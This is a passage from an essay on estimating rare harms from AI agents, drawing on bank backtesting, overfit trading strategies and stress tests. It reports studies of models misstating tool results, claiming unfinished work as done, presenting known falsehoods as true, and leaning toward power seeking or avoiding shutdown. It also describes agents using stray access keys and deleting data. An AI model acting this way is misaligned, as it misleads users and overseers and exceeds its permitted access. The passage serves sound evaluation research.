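For large n, p is close to −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Ahmadi Achachlouei applied the exact formula to AI validators.

With one million clean runs, the upper bound is three harms per million runs. If customers then start ten million runs a day, the test is consistent with anything from zero to about 30 harms a day (about 11,000 a year). The developer would need 30 million clean runs to lower the bound to one harm a day, and about 11 billion to lower it to one a year.

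If an agent caused harm in one of every ten million runs, the million-run test would find no harm about 90 per cent of the time, yet the agent would cause an average of one incident a day after release. A developer could therefore run a large, honest test, get a clean result, and still see incidents reported in the news within a week of release.

Clean tests can still be useful evidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how strongly a clean result favors one possible harm rate over another. With 520 test prompts, a clean result is about 14 times as likely if the rate is 1 in 200 as if it is 1 in 100, which is good evidence for the lower rate. But it is only 1.3 times as likely if the rate is 1 in 2,000 as if it is 1 in 1,000, which is almost no evidence for either.

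Kaur proposes a sharper test for rare harms, because running more prompts soon becomes impractical. If a test made nine out of ten unsafe models misbehave but only one in ten safe ones, a single clean run would give about as much evidence of safety as 4,400 ordinary prompts at the 1-in-1,000 rate. The nine-in-ten and one-in-ten rates are invented for illustration, and developers would have to establish the real ones. Such a test could show that an agent is the kind that uses stray keys. It would not measure how often customers leave keys lying around, so it can't replace an estimate of how often the harm will happen in use.

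### Why the runs are not independent

The rule of three assumes that each run is an independent draw from the mix of tasks customers will bring, and that the developer is reporting its only test, not the best of several.

Test runs are usually much more alike than that. Suppose the developer wrote 1,000 task templates and ran each one 1,000 times. If the agent always does the same thing on the same template, the million runs contain only 1,000 independent observations. The bound rises from three in a million to three in a thousand, which would allow 30,000 harms a day instead of 30. The actual bound is somewhere in between, because a language model's output is partly random and an agent may behave differently on a second attempt.

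Both kinds of variation can be large. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five fairly small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely answer to each request, it answered 1.6 per cent of them harmfully. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each, it answered 74 per cent harmfully at least once. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, another model's innocent-looking rewording raised the estimated chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would answer harmfully from about one in a million to 19 per cent. Testing only the original wording would have missed this roughly 200,000-fold increase.

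Failures in use can also share a cause. If a popular tool changes an error message in a way that the model misreads, thousands of companies' agents may start failing on the same afternoon. In banking terms, this is a regime shift. Steps within a single long task can also share a hidden cause. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two steps each succeed with probability r, but the agent completes both with probability r instead of r² because the same hidden condition decides both.

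A new model also has no record of its own. A bank can run a new value-at-risk model on last year's prices, but an earlier agent's records can't show what a new agent would have done, so the new agent's count starts from zero. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had been public for only about 50 working days, a fifth of the record a bank needs for one backtest.

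The old model's record is still some evidence about the new one if little has changed. The strength of that evidence depends on what the developer changed in training, and developers have started to measure it.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a study mostly by Anthropic researchers, tries to predict failures not yet seen in testing. A request that gets a harmless answer may still have, say, a 0.1 per cent chance of getting a harmful one. The researchers estimate this chance for every test request, then look at how fast it rises among the requests most likely to get a harmful answer.

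Suppose the worst request in 100 has a 0.01 per cent chance of a harmful answer and the worst in 1,000 has a 0.1 per cent chance. The negative logarithm of the probability falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a drop of a quarter. The method assumes that it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in requests. The chance of a harmful answer would then be 0.56 per cent for the worst request in 10,000 and about 2 per cent for the worst in 100,000. In practice, the researchers convert each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of how rare they are.

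For misuse, the researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000, mainly by tracking the probability of one specific harmful sentence about a dangerous substance. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the right answer 72 per cent of the time, rising to 86 per cent with 900 requests and a target of 90,000. But the average error across all settings was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have missed by much more than that. The method underestimated the risk in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical method.

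A second experiment is closer to unintended effects. The researchers wrote 100,000 sets of instructions that gave the model different jobs and personalities, then asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself. When no instructions in the sample had made the model favour the bad answer, forecasts of that answer's highest probability in the larger set were off by an average of 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. Forecasts of how many sets of instructions would produce the bad answer were off by a factor of about 11.

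Those errors would be large for a credit score, but they are quite small for a forecast of events that the testers have never seen. An objection that is harder to answer is that choosing option B in a quiz is very different from deleting a database. Jones and colleagues also drew the test and "deployment" requests from the same source, and never extrapolated by more than a factor of a thousand. An agent that runs ten million times a day will complete 3,650 times as many runs in a year as a million-run test, and its customers' tasks will not come from the developer's list.

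Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, an old method for estimating rare events, to reduce the computation needed to measure each request's risk. Jones and colleagues had often avoided that computation by tracking one fixed sentence. Angell's team alters the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, collects answers from this altered version, and weights each by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. If the original gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the altered version gives it once in 10, each such answer gets a weight of 1/1,000. In 500 samples, the original would most likely never give that answer, while the altered version would be expected to give it 50 times. Multiplying 50 by 1/1,000 and dividing by 500 gives the original rate of 1 in 10,000.

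In tests by Angell and colleagues, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute force. It requires access to the model's internal workings, which developers have and most outside reviewers do not. It is also untested on agents. An agent may take hundreds of steps, and the method has to multiply the weights for all of them, so a few runs could dominate the estimate. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend the method to several turns of conversation but haven't shown that it stays efficient.

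### Replaying past conversations

OpenAI has taken a more direct approach, the closest in AI to a bank's backtest. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take real ChatGPT conversations that OpenAI has stripped of identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies is the forecast. After release, the researchers apply the same checks to real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

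The researchers tried this on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. The best test was GPT-5.4, where they were much more disciplined than JPMorgan's reviewers. They registered their forecasts and scoring rules in March, improved the method after the model's release, and registered revised forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They later corrected two errors in the figures for the rival methods, both of which had made replay look better than it was.

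The rates below, per 100,000 replies, cover five of the 20 behaviours.

| Behaviour | Previous model in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Claiming to have finished work it had not | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Presenting as true what its own reasoning treated as false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
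| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row is the strongest evidence for the method. Misstatements about tools more than tripled from one model to the next, and replay predicted this increase almost exactly. The largest error is in the last row, where the prediction was too low by a factor of 21.

Across all 20 behaviours, replay did no better overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the previous one. It was closer on 11 of the 20, about what chance would produce. Among the 11 behaviours whose rates had changed by at least half, replay was closer on eight. This is useful because developers most need a forecast when rates have changed, but eight out of 11 is weak evidence.

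Replay looks better when compared with OpenAI's usual tests, which use difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For kinds of disallowed content whose rates had changed by at least half over three releases, replay correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, while the difficult prompts did so in seven.

Encouragingly, most of the largest errors came from differences between OpenAI's replay system and the live product, not from changes in what users were asking. If the replay system had matched the live product exactly, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI has since fixed the difference it suspects caused most of the error.

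Outsiders can use a less accurate version of this method with public data. When the researchers replayed WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. A reviewer such as METR could therefore make rough estimates without the developer's records, at least for chat.

Agents are harder to replay because the new model may run a command that the old one never ran, and letting an untested agent run it on a live system could be unsafe. For about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, Williams and colleagues used another model to simulate the tools' responses. They gave this simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to networks. A GPT-5.4 judge then had to tell real sessions from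 simulated ones. The judge chose wrongly 11.6 per cent of the time when the simulator had none of the extra help and 49.5 per cent when it had all of it, where random guessing would give 50 per cent.

That is impressive, but it is easier to look real to a judge than to predict harm. The error rates in the table come from chat, and the researchers have not published a similar comparison of forecasts and outcomes for customers' agents. OpenAI's engineers are also unusual users. If few of their sessions involve a small company with a live database, a usable key in the code and backups on the same system, replaying those sessions is unlikely to reveal a failure like the one at PocketOS.

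### Failures that nobody has listed

Counting works only for harms that someone has thought to count, so Williams and colleagues also searched the conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour. Their search would have found the calculator trick before the release of GPT-5.1, where it first appeared. They found nothing new in about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, and concluded that no new kind of misbehaviour occurred more than about 2.9 times per 100,000 replies. This assumes that there were at most ten new kinds, and that the search would notice any that occurred ten times. At ten million runs a day, a rate just under that limit would mean nearly 290 incidents daily.

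*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) examines when a developer has tested long enough. It starts from an idea I. J. Good published in 1953, that the number of kinds seen only once indicates how much remains unseen. If 60 kinds of failure have each turned up exactly once in 1,000 sessions, the chance that the next session contains a new kind is roughly 60/1,000, or 6 per cent.

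A developer who checks this figure every day and stops as soon as it looks low will tend to stop on a day when it is low by chance. Li and colleagues' method produces an upper bound that stays valid however often the developer checks. They tested it on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, which contained 538 kinds of failure. To be 95 per cent confident that the next session had less than a 10 per cent chance of showing a new kind of failure, the developer needed 3,045 sessions on average, with a correct verdict on each. Letting an AI model do most of the labelling cut the number of verified verdicts to 896 but raised the number of sessions to 8,943.

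Ten per cent is a very loose standard for an agent with access to customers' databases. Most of the failures were probably mundane, and the method counts a botched test file the same as a deleted backup. A developer could apply it to serious harms alone, but would then have few failures to learn from. The sessions must also resemble future use, or differ from it in a known way. Still, the method gives developers a principled rule for when to stop looking for surprises, which banks lack.

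### Backtesting an agent after release

Rare harms are much easier to backtest after release, because runs accumulate quickly. Suppose a developer forecasts one unauthorised deletion per 100,000 runs. It should expect 2.5 deletions in the first 250,000 runs, which is the number of exceptions a bank expects in a year, so the Basel zones apply almost unchanged. An accurate forecast would still produce five or more deletions about 11 per cent of the time, and an agent with twice the forecast rate would stay in the green zone about 44 per cent of the time. But at ten million runs a day, the backtest would take 36 minutes, compared with a year for a bank.

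If the developer waited six hours, it could count the deletions across 2.5 million runs. It would expect 25 from an agent that matched the forecast and 50 from one that deleted twice as often. With a cut-off of 37, the chance of rejecting the first agent and the chance of passing the second would each be less than 3 per cent, provided the deletions were independent. A bank would need ten years of data to test a 99 per cent value-at-risk as reliably.

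Those deletions affect real customers. A developer could limit the damage by releasing the agent to a small group first and agreeing in advance to restrict its permissions after a yellow result and withdraw it after a red one. As with banks in the yellow zone, the developer would have to show why the restriction wasn't needed.

The developer also has to know that the deletions happened. A bank learns its trading result every evening, but a deleted file may go unnoticed for months, and the customer who finds it missing may never tell the developer.

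## Trading strategies and AI benchmarks fitted to past data

A passing result is weaker evidence if the developer tried twenty versions of an agent and reported only the one that passed. This problem is well known in investment research, where a computer can try thousands of trading rules on the same price history and the researcher can then sell whichever rule would have made the most money. Such a rule often did well because of chance patterns that won't recur. Statisticians call this overfitting. AI developers run the same risk when they choose among models by their scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used for comparison. They can also train a model until it passes, which is harder to correct for than choosing among finished models.

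### How a worthless strategy comes out on top

Investors often compare strategies by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average yearly return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of those returns. A strategy that beats government bills by 5 per cent a year, with a standard deviation of 10 per cent, has a ratio of 0.5.

A short record gives only an imprecise estimate of this ratio. If a strategy's true ratio is zero, the ratio calculated from y years of returns varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√y, or 0.45 for five years. A worthless strategy therefore has only about a 1.3 per cent chance of showing a ratio above 1 over five years, but the chance that at least one will do so rises with the number of strategies a researcher tries.

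Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give a formula for the best ratio to expect from N independent strategies that are all worthless:

E[best] ≈ (1/√y) × [(1 − γ) Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))]

Here Z⁻¹ turns a probability into a point on the standard bell curve (0.975 becomes 1.96), e is about 2.718, and γ is a constant of about 0.577. With 45 strategies, the two values of Z⁻¹ are 2.01 and 2.40, so the bracket is 0.423 × 2.01 + 0.577 × 2.40, or about 2.24. For five years of data, we divide this by the square root of five, which is also about 2.24, so the best of 45 worthless strategies should show a Sharpe ratio of about 1.

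| Worthless strategies tried | Best ratio expected on 1 year | On 5 years | On 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 45 | 2.24 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 1.03 |

Bailey and colleagues say that a researcher who tries more than 45 strategies is "almost guaranteed" to find a ratio of 1, which is too strong. A few very lucky results pull up the average best ratio, but the chance that at least one of 45 strategies reaches 1 is about 44 per cent. That chance rises to 95 per cent with about 235 strategies, which a computer can try very quickly, so the warning still holds.

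The same researchers generated about four years of random prices and searched for the best monthly trading rule. They varied the day of the trade, the holding period, the loss at which to exit, and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best of the 8,800 combinations had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, although the prices contained no pattern. A standard significance test, which assumes a single attempt, gave a probability of less than 1 per cent that the true ratio was below zero.

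If the 8,800 rules had been independent, the formula would have predicted a best ratio of about 1.9. But a rule that trades on the 11th of the month holds much the same positions as one that trades on the 12th. The winner did about as well as the best of 100 independent rules would have, though this comparison is rough because it rests on one simulation. Successive versions of an AI model also behave alike, so counting each version as an independent try will overstate how much luck the developer had.

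On purely random data, the trading rule that did best on past data has later returns that average zero. Those returns can be negative on average when prices tend to return to a typical level, because the rule that gained most from an unusual rise is also the most exposed when the rise reverses.

### Two tests for a lucky winner

Researchers often hold back part of their data and test the chosen strategy on it. *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) argues that this is unreliable for trading. The researcher has usually seen the held-back data already, or at least remembers which years were good for shares. The result also depends on which years the researcher holds back. A strategy that trades weekly needs about 20 years of history before the method is worth using. Holding data back also leaves less for designing the strategy.

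The last objection, that the method ignores how many strategies the researcher tried, is only partly right. If the researcher picks one strategy and checks it once on data that nobody has seen, the number of earlier attempts doesn't bias the result. Bias arises when that strategy fails and the researcher tests another on the same data. If each worthless strategy has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one of 20 independent ones will pass.

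The alternative they propose uses the records of every variant, not just the winner:

1. Make a table of profits and losses with a row for each day and a column for each variant.
2. Cut the rows into an even number of equal blocks, such as 16.
3. Use eight blocks to choose a winner and the other eight to test it. There are 12,870 ways to split the blocks like this, and the method goes through all of them.
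4. In each split, find the variant with the best Sharpe ratio in the first half, then find its rank in the second half, counting up from the worst. Divide the rank by the number of variants plus one to get ω.
5. Calculate λ = ln(ω/(1 − ω)), which is negative when the winner falls below the median.
6. The share of splits in which λ is negative is the estimated probability of overfitting.

Suppose the best of 99 variants on one half of the data ranks 30th from the bottom on the other half. Then ω is 0.30 and λ is −0.85, and because λ is negative, this split counts towards overfitting. In one of the researchers' examples, the winner on one half fell below the median on the other in 74 per cent of splits and lost money in 78 per cent. For a real strategy they examined, the figures were about 4 and 3 per cent.

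They suggest rejecting a strategy if the estimated probability is above 5 per cent. This threshold would sometimes reject good strategies. If all 99 variants were equally good, the winner on one half of the data would fall below the median on the other half about half the time. A low probability can also mislead, because the winner may reliably beat the other variants and still lose money. A researcher who deletes the failed variants makes the calculation meaningless.

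Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, instead correct the winner's own ratio. Their formula accounts for the number of trials and for returns that don't follow a bell curve:

DSR = Z[(SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − s × SR + (k − 1) × SR²/4)]

SR is the winning strategy's daily Sharpe ratio and T is the number of days. The skewness s is negative when large losses outweigh large gains, and the kurtosis k rises with the frequency of extreme returns. Z converts the result to a probability. SR₀ is the hurdle, the best ratio to expect from worthless strategies. It equals the bracket in the earlier formula times the standard deviation of the ratios across all the trials.

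*Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018), a blog post with code, works through the example of a strategy with an impressive annual Sharpe ratio of 2.5 over 1,250 days. The strategy was the best of 100 trials whose annual ratios had a variance of 0.5, which sets the hurdle at about 1.79. With a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 10, the deflated ratio is 0.90, below the usual standard of 0.95. If the strategy had been the only one tried, the hurdle would have been zero and the same formula would have given more than 0.9999.

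The formula's result of 0.90 means that a strategy whose true ratio only equalled the hurdle would do this well about 10 per cent of the time. The post wrongly interprets this as a 90 per cent chance that the strategy really makes money. That chance also depends on how common good strategies are, and in trading they are probably rare.

*Backtesting* describes a simpler correction, which converts the Sharpe ratio into a t-ratio (the number of standard errors from zero) and raises the pass mark as the number of tests grows. A Sharpe ratio of 1 over five years gives a t-ratio of 2.24, enough to pass a single test at the 5 per cent level. If the researcher runs 45 tests and divides the 5 per cent by 45, the pass mark rises to 3.26, which requires a Sharpe ratio of 1.46 over the same period.

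### How marketed strategies did after launch

*All that glitters is not gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) compared the backtests of 888 algorithms with their performance on at least six months of later data. The algorithms came from Quantopian, a website where users wrote and tested trading strategies. Differences in backtested Sharpe ratios explained less than 2.5 per cent of the variation in later performance. The gap between backtested and later performance was larger for strategies that their designers had backtested more often, as one would expect if repeated backtesting caused the overfitting.

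The backtests were poor guides, but the 2.5 per cent figure makes them look worse than they were, because no forecast could have done very well over only six months. Chance alone gives a Sharpe ratio measured over that period a standard deviation of about 1.4. If the algorithms' true ratios differed with a standard deviation of 0.5, even someone who knew every true ratio could explain only about 11 per cent of the variation in the measured ones.

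Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez examined strategies with longer records, which investment banks had sold to clients. They started with about 3,000 and kept 215 that had enough data, according to Mathematical Investor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017). These averaged 10.7 years of backtest and 4.6 years of live results. LeCompte's *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products* gives the median Sharpe ratio as 1.20 in the backtests and 0.31 after launch, with a median fall of 73 per cent. Only 18 strategies did as well live as in their backtests, and 65 did worse than a safe investment.

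The 2008 crisis explains little of this fall. When the researchers compared only the three years on either side of each launch, the median fall was still 62 per cent. Complexity mattered more, and Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (2018) reports that the fall was over 30 percentage points larger for the most complex strategies than for the simplest. This fits the theory, because a strategy with five on-off settings has 32 possible versions and one with seven has 128. LeCompte cautions that markets may also have adapted, for example because other investors copied the strategies.

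Strategies that banks later withdrew may have done even worse. Risk.net's *Banks shelving alternative beta products at increasing pace* reports that their Sharpe ratios fell by 90 per cent, while investors typically allow for a fall of 50 per cent.

*Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (Liu, 2026) offers a different explanation for much of the decline. Liu studied 1,726 strategies from ten institutions, adjusting all returns to the same level of risk. Among strategies with a full year of live results, the average return fell from 4.1 per cent in the twelve months before launch to 1.0 per cent in the twelve months after. Much of what looked like skill before launch was shared by other strategies of the same type, and backtests had almost no value for predicting live returns relative to those peers. Returns also fell more for strategies launched after an unusually good run for their type,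 with a difference of over four percentage points between the extremes.

A bank can therefore mislead its clients without trying thousands of variants, by launching each type of strategy just after that type has done well. Liu works for the asset manager that supplied the data, though the firm had no financial interest in the strategies. The data omit strategies that banks tested but never launched, as in most such studies.

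Comparing test results with peers would also help AI developers. If a new agent does far better than its predecessor on a safety test, and every competitor's latest agent does too, the whole industry may have improved. But the test may also have become too easy, or its tasks may have ended up in everyone's training data.

### Test answers in the training data

SWE-bench Verified was for a while the standard benchmark for AI coding. Its 500 tasks come from bug reports in open-source projects, and a model has to write a fix that passes the project's tests. The reports and original fixes are public, so they can easily end up in a model's training data.

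In February 2026, OpenAI said that the benchmark, which it had helped to create, had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. The two faults make each other worse. If a test accepts only the original fix, or something very close to it, a model that has memorized the fix has an advantage over one that solves the problem in its own way. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may then reflect better memory.

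The deflated Sharpe ratio corrects for luck, so it would not help with leaked answers. A model that has memorised a fifth of the answers will get them right even if it is the only version its developer ever tried. Running the same tasks more often would make the score more precise but leave it inflated. The developer has to replace the tasks, or at least remove the ones that leaked.

Agent safety tests can also leak into training data, especially when researchers publish the scenarios along with the model's bad behaviour and an explanation of what it should have done. Publishing these details helps other researchers check the work, but future models may then be trained on the answers.

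### Publishing the best of several variants

On Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models, users see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how the site let a few companies test several variants privately and publish only the score of the variant they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon were among the companies that benefited most.

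In the paper's simulations, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. On the Arena's scale, a model with that lead should win about 64 per cent of votes against the other model. The researchers also submitted multiple variants to the real site and found an advantage even when the underlying models were identical or nearly identical. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with the favoured companies, but this doesn't affect the statistical argument.

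A company can legitimately choose the best of ten models to release, since users benefit if that model really is better. Its published score is too high only by the amount due to luck, and scoring it again using only new votes would remove that excess.

The same thing could happen in a test of unintended effects. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of an agent, each of which makes an average of one unauthorised deletion per 100 tasks, and tests every version on 1,000 tasks. The versions will average about ten deletions, but the best should have only four or five. If the developer releases that version and publishes its result, the reported rate will be half the true rate or less, even though the developer ran every test honestly. If it tested the same version on 1,000 new tasks, it would probably count about ten deletions.

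Luck of this kind matters less when harm is so rare that most versions have no failures. If the developer tried 20 versions and chose one that had no failures in a million runs, the 95 per cent upper bound on its harm rate rises from three per million to about six per million (ln(20/0.05)). For 1,000 versions, it rises to about ten per million. A developer could make this correction in a minute if it had recorded how many versions it tried.

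### Training until the test passes

A trading researcher who knows which trades lost money can add rules that would have avoided them. Each such rule improves the backtest, even if it has nothing to do with why the trades failed. AI developers can fit a model to known failures far more efficiently, because training changes its behaviour directly and they don't have to wait for a variant that happens to do well.

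Suppose an agent uses stray access keys in 50 simulated folders. The developer trains it on examples in which the right response is to leave the key alone, and it uses none on the next test. The agent may have learned not to use access that nobody gave it. Or it may have learned only to avoid files with names like those in the examples, and could still use a key pasted into an old email. It would get a perfect score either way. If the developer needed only one attempt, correcting for the number of attempts would not change that score.

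Training on failures is still worthwhile because it is one of the main ways to make an agent safer. Banks also adjust a credit score after it makes wrong predictions, and then check it against later loans. Similarly, the developer could test the agent on keys in new places, using tasks written by people who had not seen the training examples.

In SecureBio's retest of GPT-6.2 Astra, the corrected variant refused requests. Its refusals are stronger evidence that the flaw was fixed if those requests were new than if they were the ones that had exposed it.

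### Why some rankings survive new tests

Machine-learning researchers have reused some benchmarks for years without the collapse in performance on new data that trading results would suggest. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and Shankar (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs used to compare models for most of a decade. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs, but the models stayed in nearly the same order, and gains on the old test corresponded to larger gains on the new one. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop mainly to slightly harder photographs rather than to overfitting.

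A similar check on school mathematics had more mixed results. Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI (2024) wrote new problems to match a popular benchmark, and some language models were up to 8 per cent less accurate on them than on the original. The strongest models showed little sign of overfitting.

The size of the test explains much of the difference between ImageNet and trading. Researchers usually score ImageNet models on 50,000 photographs. For a model that is right 75 per cent of the time, chance moves the score by about 0.2 percentage points, so the best of 1,000 equally good models would gain about 0.6 points by luck. Real differences between models are often much larger. In trading, a Sharpe ratio estimated from five years of data has a standard deviation of 0.45, and a true ratio of 0.5 would be quite good.

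Agent safety tests are usually closer to trading in this respect. They often have hundreds of tasks rather than tens of thousands, and the result may depend on a handful of failures. The developer also needs an accurate estimate of how often an agent causes harm, as well as a ranking, because the safest agent on both an old test and a new one can still delete files far more often than the old test predicted. The ImageNet models kept their order but lost over a tenth of their accuracy. A drop like that would be a serious error if a release depended on staying below a fixed rate of harm.

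### Logs, sealed tests and corrections

Of the remedies from trading, a complete log of attempts takes the least work, and the others depend on it. Bailey and colleagues argue that nobody can assess the risk that a backtest is overfit without knowing the number of trials. An AI developer already keeps records of its training runs, so the main task is deciding what counts as an attempt. The log should include changes to the scoring as well as new versions of the model. METR published all three of its time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which differed only in how METR scored cheating. A developer that published only the most convenient estimate would be selecting among results, even though the model was the same in each.

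With such a log, a developer could use the test for backtest overfitting almost unchanged, putting tasks in the rows instead of days. If 30 versions each attempted the same 800 tasks, the developer could divide the tasks into 16 blocks of 50 and check whether the version with the fewest failures in half of the blocks also did well in the other half. Tasks built from the same template would have to stay in the same block. The method would detect a version that was chosen because it got lucky, but not leaked tasks or training aimed at the test, because those would improve results in both halves.

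Sealed tests deal with all three problems, and they should work better for agents than for trading. A trading researcher cannot produce another twenty years of market history, and the purest form of the method is to wait for new data. Bailey and colleagues praise two researchers who presented a strategy at a conference and promised to publish its results on the following six months of data. OpenAI's registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 followed the same principle. But an AI developer can also pay people to write new tasks whenever it needs them and have results within days.

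Someone outside the training team would have to keep those tasks, run them on the version chosen for release, and retire them once the developer had seen them. If the agent failed, the next version would need new tasks. Realistic environments for agents are expensive to write, and a new test can easily turn out harder than the one it replaces, as the ImageNet study shows. An agent that runs on the developer's servers may also leave a copy of every sealed task in the developer's records, so an outside reviewer would need an agreement that nobody could use those records for training.

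No leading developer appears to publish how many versions, fixes or scoring changes preceded an agent's safety results. Only partial records exist, such as SecureBio's account of the variant that failed. These counts would be particularly useful for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released seven weeks after it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. A bank's validator would want to know how many versions OpenAI tested in those seven weeks, and whether it had trained any of them on tasks like those GPT-6.1 failed.

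## Bank stress tests that missed the failures that came

Even a sealed test can find only the dangers its writers thought to include. Bank supervisors met this problem with stress tests well before AI developers did. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies at the centre of US mortgage finance, passed a stress test every quarter for six years until the government had to rescue them in 2008. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023 after interest rates rose sharply. Supervisors had not yet given it a stress test, and their main scenarios assumed that rates would fall.

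### From a scenario to a capital requirement

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2026) applies to banks with at least $100 billion in assets. The Fed starts by writing a scenario. In the 2026 scenario, US unemployment rises to 10 per cent, house prices fall by about 30 per cent and commercial property prices fall by 39 per cent, according to RegReport's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026).

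Judge describes what happens next in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, a 2025 paper for Microsoft. The banks supply data on what they own and owe, and the supervisor runs the data through its own model. The model estimates, for example, what share of borrowers would stop paying if unemployment rose and how much the bank would lose on each of their loans. If the scenario would leave a bank with too little capital (shareholders' money that can absorb losses), the supervisor usually makes it build up more by cutting dividends and share buybacks.

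Suppose a bank has $100 billion of risk-weighted assets and $12 billion of capital, or 12 per cent. The model projects that in the recession the bank would lose $8 billion on loans and trades and earn $4 billion from everything else. Its capital would fall to $8 billion, or 8 per cent. The drop of four percentage points becomes, roughly, the bank's "stress capital buffer", which it has to hold on top of an ordinary minimum of 4.5 per cent. American Action Forum's *The Evolution of Bank Stress Testing* says that large banks also use the scenarios to check their own models, and that preparing for the test can reveal weaknesses that daily risk management may miss.

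US supervisors first ran such a test on the 19 largest banks in early 2009, during the financial crisis. Judge attributes much of its credibility to the $700 billion that Congress had already given the Treasury, which could use it to recapitalise any bank that failed the test and couldn't raise funds from investors. Without that money, supervisors would have hesitated to announce that a big bank was weak, because doing so might have started a panic. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, made the same point in a speech (Federal Reserve, 2025) and noted that the scenario was harsher than most forecasters expected.

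AI developers don't need a public fund, because a failed agent test doesn't start a bank run. But their testers also have reason to soften a bad result if nobody knows what to do about it. When OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update to GPT-4o, it had an earlier version to go back to. Testers can report a failure much more easily if the developer keeps an older model running or has a version with fewer permissions ready.

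### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

By mid-2008, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac owned or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of home loans. A 1992 law had created a supervisor for them, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and told it to design a stress test. OFHEO took almost ten years to do so, and the test came into force in 2002. Observers called it state of the art, and three prominent economists said the companies' risk of insolvency was "effectively zero" if they met the standard. The companies met it in all 24 quarters to June 2008. That September the government declared them insolvent and took control, and they eventually needed $187.5 billion from the Treasury.

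Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, rebuilt the part of the stress test covering 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three quarters of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's business. OFHEO, their regulator, had fitted its default model to loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never refitted it. To separate faults in the model from faults in the scenario, they ran the model with the house prices and interest rates that actually occurred. It still predicted that about 0.5 per cent of loans would default within two years. The actual figure was about 2.0 per cent for loans on the books at the end of 2007, and it rose to 2.5 per cent in 2008.

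Borrowers had changed since the 1990s. In the old data, someone who had borrowed over 90 per cent of a home's value was about four times as likely to default as someone who had borrowed under 60 per cent. By the end of 2008, the ratio in newer data was 16. Frame and colleagues found that refitting the same formula every quarter, using data OFHEO could have had at the time, would have roughly halved the forecast errors during the housing bust.

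They then ran OFHEO's ten-year scenario through three versions of the model. The law already required capital of 0.45 per cent against these guarantees, so the stress test raised the requirement only if its projected losses exceeded that figure.

| Model | Projected losses first exceed 0.45 per cent | Projected losses at the takeover |
|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's, never refitted | Third quarter of 2008 | 0.51 per cent |
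| Same formula, refitted quarterly | Fourth quarter of 2007 | 1.7 per cent |
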